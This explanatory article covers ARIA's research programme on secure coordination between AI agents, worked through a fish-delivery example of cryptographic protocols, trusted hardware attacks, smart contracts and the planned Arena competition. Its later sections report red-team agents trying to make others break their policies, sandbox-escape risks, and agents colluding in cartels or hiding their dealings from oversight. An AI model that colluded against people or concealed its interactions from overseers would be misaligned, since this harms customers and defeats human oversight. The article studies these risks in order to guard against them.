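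The programme is based on the claim that researchers can work on coordination separately from intelligence and alignment, even with agents that ARIA calls "stupid" and "misaligned". One good reason to believe this is that many safeguards work the same way for any agent. A bank that enforces a $100 payment limit will refuse a $120 payment whether the purchasing agent is clever, foolish or working for a thief. But an agent must do some things itself before any such check applies.

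### From a wish to a protocol

ARIA divides the agent's work into four components.

| Component | Starts from | Produces | In the delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement gathering | The user's loosely stated wishes | A security policy | At most $100, at or below 4 °C, and no details of the shop's other suppliers |
| Negotiation | Each side's policy | A shared policy | $80, with proof of temperature but no access to the courier's full records |
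| Security reasoner | The policy | A working protocol | Signed readings, a proof about them, and payment once the proof is valid |
| Report | A record of what happened | A short statement that the user can check | "Delivered at 15:40, never above 4 °C", with the evidence attached |

ARIA expects its work on tools to focus mostly on negotiation and the security reasoner. It suggests dividing the reasoner's job further, among three programs. The first would describe what a perfectly honest go-between would do for the two firms, the second would find cryptography that gives the same result without the go-between, and the third would write the code.

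ARIA also describes four levels of skill for the reasoner:

1. A *security assistant* helps a person who makes the decisions.
2. A *security orchestrator* plans the work and chooses from approved tools, but does not design protocols.
3. A *security engineer* designs and builds complex protocols on its own.
4. A *security researcher* discovers new cryptographic methods and new kinds of vulnerability.

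For a fish delivery, the second level is probably enough. Experts missed the flaw in the Needham-Schroeder protocol for 17 years, and a protocol that an agent invents for one order will get far less scrutiny. ARIA hopes agents will also be able to produce a security proof for each new protocol. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a University of Edinburgh team that is building a security reasoner and an RDI Foundation team that is developing and testing agents' ability to audit and verify cryptographic protocols.

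### Proving one fact and nothing else

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A method that Claus Schnorr published a few years later is one of the simplest to follow. It uses a fixed point G on an elliptic curve, as the certificates for connected cars do. The robot has a secret number x, and the cold store knows the public key X = xG. The robot proves that it has x as follows:

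1. The robot picks a new random number r and sends R = rG.
2. The cold store replies with a random number c.
3. The robot sends z = r + cx.
4. The cold store checks that zG = R + cX.

An impostor who guessed c in advance could prepare an R that works for that c but no other. Anyone who could answer two different values of c for the same R could also calculate x from the answers, since x = (z₁ − z₂)/(c₁ − c₂). So only a party that has x, or could calculate it, can answer reliably. The cold store learns nothing about x, because it could have produced an equally convincing record by itself by choosing z and c first and then calculating R = zG − cX.

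In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, if secure encryption exists, zero-knowledge proofs are possible for any statement that has a proof a computer can check quickly. For example, if the robot's thermometer signs a reading every minute, the courier could prove that all 60 readings from the journey carry valid signatures and that none exceeds 4 °C, without revealing the readings. From the full log, the shop might be able to tell when the robot opened its lid for other customers.

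Producing such a proof can take many times as much computing as checking the readings. ARIA considers these methods impractical for many applications so far, although funding from the cryptocurrency industry has helped speed them up and companies including Google have adopted them. A proof about the readings is also only as reliable as the readings, which could be wrong if, for example, the thermometer is beside the cooling vent.

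### What two lists have in common

The shop can take deliveries on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The courier has a robot free on Tuesday, Wednesday and Saturday. Neither firm wants to show the other its whole week. For instance, the shop could tell from the courier's free days how badly the courier needs work. *Private set intersection* finds the items that two lists share without revealing the rest. Catherine Meadows published an early method in 1986, and many later ones use the same idea.

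Each day has a publicly known number. The shop chooses a secret exponent, here 3, and the courier chooses 5. They do all calculations modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. The shop raises its numbers to the power 3 and sends the results.
2. The courier raises these to the power 5 and returns them in the same order. It also raises its own numbers to the power 5, shuffles them and sends them.
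3. The shop raises the courier's numbers to the power 3 and compares the two lists.

| List | Day | Public number | After the owner's exponent | After both exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Monday | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Shop | Wednesday | 4 | 18 | **3** |
| Shop | Friday | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Courier | Tuesday | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Courier | Wednesday | 4 | 12 | **3** |
| Courier | Saturday | 9 | 8 | 6 |

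Applying the two exponents in either order gives the same result, since (m³)⁵ = (m⁵)³. A day on both lists therefore ends up as the same number. The shop finds a 3 in both lists and knows it came from Wednesday. It also sees 12 and 6, but cannot tell which days they stand for without the courier's exponent. With a number as small as 23, anyone could try every exponent. Real versions use numbers hundreds of digits long, or elliptic curves, and use a hash to choose each item's public number.

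The method hides the lists but does not check them, so the shop could learn the courier's entire week by entering all seven days. Each firm also learns how long the other's list is, and the courier has to rely on the shop to tell it the answer.

ARIA is considering a competition in which agents would earn points for finding the data they have in common and lose points if any of them learned more than that. The organisers would not mention private set intersection, so the agents would have to realise for themselves that cryptography could help.

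### Protected processors and the attacks of 2025

Many negotiations would be easy with an honest go-between that heard each firm's limit, announced a price or "no deal", and then forgot everything. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, is meant to do this job. Intel began selling processors with one well-known version, SGX, in 2015. The processor encrypts the area's memory so that the machine's operator should not be able to read it. It also hashes the program inside and signs the hash with a key that ultimately depends on the manufacturer. The firms can inspect the program beforehand and compare its hash with the signed one.

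The program still needs careful design, because its result can reveal the inputs that encryption protects. Suppose the shop would pay up to $100, the courier would accept as little as $70, and the program sets the price halfway between, at $85. The shop knows its own limit, so it can work out the courier's.

In *NDAI Agreements* (2025), Stephenson, Miller and colleagues apply such hardware to an old problem in selling ideas. An inventor has to reveal an invention before a buyer will pay for it, and the buyer can then copy it without paying. In their model, the two sides' agents meet inside the hardware, where the buyer's agent examines the invention. If there is no deal, the information never leaves. Even when agents can make mistakes, limiting how much the buyer's agent can spend preserves most of the benefit in the model.

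In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks on this hardware. A team led from KU Leuven in Belgium presented Battering RAM. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University presented WireTap and later, with the company Synkhronix, TEE.fail. In each attack, the attacker puts a small device between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of the equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
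| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Broke the protection on Intel and AMD server processors |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted the key that signs SGX's evidence |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted such keys from newer machines and undermined Nvidia's evidence too |

To save time, these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same text, so somebody who watches the memory can recognise repetitions. They also do not fully check that the memory's contents are current. Anyone who holds a stolen signing key can produce false evidence about programs running anywhere.

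Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable if the threat is a remote hacker, but it does not protect the shop if the machine is in the courier's office, which brings back the malicious host problem of the 1990s. The shop and the courier could use a cloud provider's machine instead, but then they would have to trust the provider.

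ARIA says that secure hardware gives weaker guarantees than cryptography, and proposes using the hardware now for transactions where little money is at stake. Cryptography would cover valuable transactions that are simple enough or can bear the extra cost. A single delivery is easily small enough for secure hardware. But if one machine negotiates thousands of deliveries a day, an attacker can recover the price of a $1,000 device from a very small gain on each.

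### Programs that read each other

If a processor can show one firm which program the other is running, the firms can also make promises that depend on each other's programs. Suppose a shop and a courier both know they will deal only once, and that neither can check the other's conduct until it is too late. The table gives the shop's gain in dollars first, then the courier's.

| | Courier keeps the fish cold | Courier saves on cooling |
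|---|---|---|
| Shop pays | 30, 30 | −20, 50 |
| Shop withholds payment | 50, −20 | 0, 0 |

Each firm gains more by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up with nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which each side submits a program that can read the other's. The shop could submit a program that pays only if the courier's program is identical to its own. Both firms can use the same program because a common rule adapts it to each role. If the courier submits that program, each firm gains $30; otherwise the courier cannot gain anything.

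This arrangement fails if the two programs' texts differ by even one space. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz, Patrick LaVictoire and others replaced the text comparison with a search for a proof. Their program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate, and two such programs cooperate even if different people wrote them. In 2022 Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied a rule that sounds more generous, which is to cooperate unless the program finds a proof that the other will cheat. They found that two programs following this rule cheat each other. A proof of cheating would lead both to cheat, and by a theorem in logic this is enough for such a proof to exist.

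These results concern short programs with exact rules. Nobody can prove in this way what a large language model will do, and its owner may not want to show its contents to a competitor. It is more practical to let the models negotiate and then put the money under the control of a small conventional program that both sides can read. Even then, the signed hash identifies only the program, so the courier could run it faithfully while an employee switches off the cooler.

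Binding promises can also prevent agreements. A courier can credibly commit to a program that accepts nothing below $99, and a shop to one that pays no more than $71. If each does so before reading the other's program, they lose a deal that would have suited both.

### Agreements that agents write themselves

Nick Szabo coined the term *smart contract* in 1994 for software that carries out an agreement automatically. A simple agreement can remove the dilemma above. Suppose both firms deposit money and agree that whoever cheats pays the other $30. A courier that saves on cooling while the shop pays now gains $50 − $30 = $20, less than the $30 it would earn honestly. Keeping the agreement is also better if the other side cheats, since −$20 + $30 = $10 is more than the $0 a firm gets when both cheat.

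Agents seem to need some such arrangement. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent language models consistently cheat in dilemmas played only once, whether or not they reason before answering. Earlier work had found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. The paper therefore compared mechanisms meant to make cooperation worthwhile, including contracts with payments that depend on what each player does.

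Samuele Marro and colleagues studied whether agents could write such contracts themselves, in one of ARIA's exploratory projects. In ARIA's interview *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro reports that agents produced useful contracts and enforced them as smart contracts on a blockchain. The interview does not describe the tests or give success rates, so it supports the claim that agents can do this but does not show how often they do it well. Marro also says the resulting enforcement "cannot be undermined". That seems too strong, because a program on a blockchain still depends on someone to report whether the fish stayed cold.

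*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies how agents develop contracts and negotiate their terms, in forms ranging from natural language to formal code. According to the paper, contracts that language-model agents negotiate and carry out themselves are largely unexplored. Marro now leads Dovetail, an ARIA project on designing protocols automatically, and wants to extend the work from two agents to as many as 1,000.

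Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai Say Two AI Agents Have Signed the First Ricardian* reports that the two companies presented a deal between AI agents as a commercial first. They said that two incorporated agents had negotiated, signed and carried out a *Ricardian contract*, a format Ian Grigg introduced in 1996 to connect legal prose with machine-readable data. The announcement came from the companies involved, and one completed deal is little evidence of what would happen in a dispute.

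The research organisation Basis has approached the problem with a programming language called Pact. Kiran Gopinathan of Basis led an exploratory project for ARIA on formally verified coordination. Pact is a *choreographic* language, in which one program describes what all the participants do, instead of a separate program for each. Every Pact protocol also corresponds to exactly one formal game, which specifies the participants' choices and preferences. Agents could propose such protocols to each other and analyse them before agreeing.

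The language can also represent what an agent assumes about the world, such as how good the books in a market tend to be. In the delivery, the assumption is how often couriers' coolers work. Suppose the shop gains $60 from a cold delivery and loses $240 if the fish spoils. If it expects 90% of coolers to work, the order is worth 0.9 · 60 − 0.1 · 240 = $30 on average. At 75%, the order loses $15 on average, and the agent should refuse it. Putting the assumption in the protocol lets the firms see what they disagree about, but Pact cannot supply the correct percentage. Basis has published an initial design and an example of a decision-making strategy, an early step towards the large markets of agents it has in mind.

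AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract* argues that contracts may still not cover everything that might go wrong, even when drafting them costs almost nothing, because there are limits to how many possibilities anyone can compute. It also notes that a court enforces a contract only if somebody can show a breach, and expresses doubt that data logs or a model's own explanation would meet the legal standard. Every US state also restricts legal drafting by non-lawyers, and these restrictions may apply to AI agents.

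### Evidence of a physical act

ARIA illustrates its aims with a cartoon in which a user asks a chatbot for a sandwich. Before replying "Okay", the chatbot runs a private auction among bakeries, has a drone deliver the bread, checks the bread for an unclonable tag and verifies a proof that a robot made the sandwich correctly, all out of the user's sight. Unclonable tags have existed for more than twenty years, but proof of what the robot did is still a research goal.

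Ravikanth Pappu, Ben Recht and colleagues described such a tag in the journal *Science* in 2002, a small piece of clear epoxy containing tiny glass spheres. When a laser shines through the tag, the spheres scatter the light into a pattern of bright and dark speckles, and changing the laser's angle slightly gives a quite different pattern. The issuer records the patterns for many angles before handing over the tag. To check the tag later, the issuer picks one of those angles at random, compares the new pattern with the record and does not use that angle again. To copy the tag, a forger would have to place every sphere in almost exactly the right position.

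Chips can do something similar with small differences that arise during manufacture, such as how fast signals travel through supposedly identical circuits. Manufacturers already sell chips with this feature, called a *physically unclonable function*. Its responses vary a little with temperature and age, so the chip has to correct errors. A more serious weakness of some designs is that software may easily imitate them even if nobody can copy the hardware. In 2010 Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues showed that machine learning could predict the responses of several types after seeing enough examples.

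A tag on the crate can show that the same crate arrived, although somebody may have replaced the fish. Kleppmann (2026), in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, proposes to fill such gaps with evidence from business records. Kleppmann's centre, led from Cambridge, has a £2.4 million grant from ARIA. The main example is a steel company that says it used hydrogen and renewable electricity instead of coke. No test of the steel can show where the electricity came from, so the company would prove its claim indirectly:

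1. It downloads its transactions from its bank and uses a tool such as TLSNotary to prove that they really came from the bank's website.
2. It links each payment to a digital invoice with data on the product and its emissions.
3. Its suppliers provide similar proofs for the hydrogen and electricity they sold.
4. A zero-knowledge proof combines all this and shows that the company bought the right inputs and no coke, without revealing the invoices.

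Kleppmann adds that the company must prove it is not reselling another producer's steel. The claim that it bought no coke seems hardest to prove, because a second bank account or a purchase through a sister company would not appear in the records. Signed sensor readings and inspectors' certificates can add evidence, but each comes from a party the buyer has to trust.

In *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, CCTI says it wants to verify such claims without trusted intermediaries. The steel example relies on a bank, suppliers and perhaps an inspector, so it would be more accurate to say that it needs no *new* intermediary. This could still be an improvement, because a dishonest company would have to make several independent records agree, which is harder than writing one false report.

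Kleppmann and a doctoral student, Jessica Man, have already worked out a narrower case in *Emission Impossible*, which shows how a data centre operator could prove to each customer the carbon emissions from their computing. The paper covers only emissions from electricity, not those from making the hardware.

A robot's action leaves no bank record. ARIA lists "unforgeable physical receipts", or cryptographic proof that a robot performed a specific action, as a possible challenge for competitors. It has also funded Amanda Prorok at Cambridge to embed watermarks in robots' movements. A similar idea appeared in control engineering in 2009, when Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed adding small secret variations to a machine's commands and checking whether its sensors showed the expected effect. If an attacker replayed old sensor data, it would not match the variations. A camera at the shop's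 back door might one day check the robot's movements in a similar way. However, a watermark could identify the program behind a movement without showing that the robot left the right crate.

| Evidence | State in late 2026 | What remains to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Unclonable tag or chip | In commercial use | Whoever registered it, and its link to the goods |
| Signed sensor reading | In commercial use | The sensor's position and condition |
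| Proof of a data centre's emissions | Published method | The meters and the records |
| Proof of how a product was made | Funded research | Banks, suppliers, inspectors and complete records |
| Watermark in a robot's movements | Funded research | The observer, and the link between movement and result |
| Receipt for a robot's action | Possible competition task | Not known until somebody proposes a design |

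Other ARIA projects are at an earlier stage. The company Matta is collecting data from automated manufacturing for others to use, and exploratory projects looked at molecular memory and at measuring how robots interact physically. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) also covers work on DNA watermarks and tamper-resistant sensors.

### The Arena

ARIA plans to test these tools in a competition called the Arena. It now describes the Arena as a physical site in the UK where agents will run the organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services. ARIA is building the site with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design and expects to open it in early 2027. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) had set the launch for October 2026 and described an Arena that would be purely digital at first, with physical tasks added later.

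Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while *red teams* will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. Under the March plan, a red team's agent has no task except to make another agent break its security policy, for instance by revealing private data. Red teams address a weakness in most of the published experiments, which used fixed attacks, because they can study a defence and return with a better attack the following quarter. ARIA also intends to enter its own standard agent and red team for comparison.

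ARIA proposed giving every agent two scores, one for *utility* (how well it completes its tasks) and one for *security* (how well it respects its policy). An agent that never talks to anyone leaks nothing and is useless, so security alone would reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose three agents each attempt 100 tasks:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Policy broken |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 times |
| B | 70 | 2 times |
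| C | 60 | 5 times |

B is better than C in both respects. Whether B is better than A depends on how much damage a breach would do, which differs between a fish delivery and a hospital. ARIA proposes showing both scores on one graph, which leaves that decision to the user. It also wants to measure the cost of each task and how well an agent does across different challenges.

The call for proposals mentions an initial prize pool of £8 million, with £250,000 to share each quarter and a £1 million grand prize each season. Winners must open-source their agents before they can collect the money. Large prizes will attract attacks on the competition. ARIA asked the Arena's builders to guard against agents that break out of their sandboxes, theft of other teams' strategies and attempts to overload the system. It also expects Sybil attacks on the leaderboard.

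The harder tasks that ARIA has considered include running a profitable business, teaching a new laboratory method to an untrusted competitor who must repeat it independently, and mapping a disaster site with rival teams of robots, some of which send false information. The scores for such tasks will depend on how well the organisers write the security policies. If a policy forbids an agent to reveal customers' names but not to fix prices with a rival, an agent that fixes prices could win on both measures.

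### ARIA's own worries

ARIA warns that by making the physical world easier to verify, the programme could create new openings for attackers and new forms of surveillance. For example, a camera used to prove a delivery may also film the neighbours. A zero-knowledge proof can keep the footage from the courier, but whoever records it could still use it for another purpose. ARIA says it will ban uses that could lead to surveillance and will not allow the Arena's agents to infer things about people from biometric data. These rules apply only to the programme's participants, so they do not bind people who later download its open-source tools.

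ARIA worries that early versions of the agents might leak their users' information if many people adopt them too soon. It plans to publish work after 60 days by default, or later if a vulnerability needs fixing first. It also worries that only wealthy users might benefit, and offers smaller teams computing credits and hardware. ARIA acknowledges that some researchers would rather build AI that only gives advice than AI that acts, but argues that agents are coming anyway and need sound infrastructure.

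The most difficult worry is that agents which learn cryptography could "collude and cartelise against humans", because the tools that make an honest contract reliable would work just as well for price fixing. If two couriers secretly agree to charge $100 instead of $70, each can win customers by quietly charging $95, and such cheating often breaks up a cartel. A program in protected hardware that sets both prices would prevent this cheating, and could also hide the agreement from a competition authority.

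ARIA's list of things that agents can do and people cannot includes hiding the nature of their interactions from oversight. ARIA therefore presents concealment as an opportunity here and as a danger elsewhere in the same document. Researchers need to study hidden messages to detect them, but a programme that publishes its results will help both those who detect such messages and those who hide them.

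### Whether coordination can be separated from alignment

Much of the work described here does not depend on what the agents want. Private set intersection hides the courier's free days even from a greedy shop, and a $30 penalty deters even a selfish courier. ARIA can therefore make progress on such tools before anyone has solved alignment, and without assuming that agents are honest with strangers.

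The first of its four components is harder to separate from alignment. To turn "get the fish here by four" into a security policy, an agent has to understand what its owner would accept, which is a large part of alignment. ARIA asks under this heading how to avoid losing control when an agent has the wrong goal. If the agent writes a policy that permits $1,000 instead of $100, the negotiation can still be fair, the protocol can be flawless, and the final report can prove that everyone kept to the terms. Only the owner's review of the policy would catch the error.

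Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, also challenge the separation, but on different grounds. They argue that good rules cannot always produce good outcomes, and that agents must also be *prosocial*, meaning that they give some weight to the welfare of others. Marro is a co-author, so this objection comes from within ARIA's own programme. In experiments with language models that shared resources or played standard dilemmas, prosocial agents did better.

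In the earlier payment example, suppose each agent adds to its own gain the other's gain multiplied by a weight w. When the shop pays, an honest courier's total is 30 + 30w, and a dishonest one's is 50 − 20w. Honesty gives the higher total when w is greater than 0.4, even without a penalty or a thermometer. This weighting would be most useful where a contract leaves something out. For example, if the back door is blocked and the contract does not cover that, a prosocial dispatch agent has a reason to telephone the shop instead of leaving the crate in the sun.

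But the courier's owner might not want an agent that gives the shop's gain so much weight. A prosocial agent that meets a selfish one in this game loses $20 while the selfish one gains $50, so firms would be tempted to deploy selfish agents and present them as prosocial. Huang and colleagues report that prosocial behaviour can also benefit the agents that practise it, but a buyer still has to find out which kind of agent it faces. Mechanisms such as deposits and penalties remain useful because they work even when the buyer doesn't know.

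Separation works least well for people outside the agreement. The two couriers in the cartel could pass every check that ARIA proposes, since both kept their promises and neither leaked the other's data. Nobody asked their customers for a security policy. To protect customers, somebody has to limit what agents may agree to, and either build agents that respect those limits or keep enough access to the agents' dealings to detect violations.
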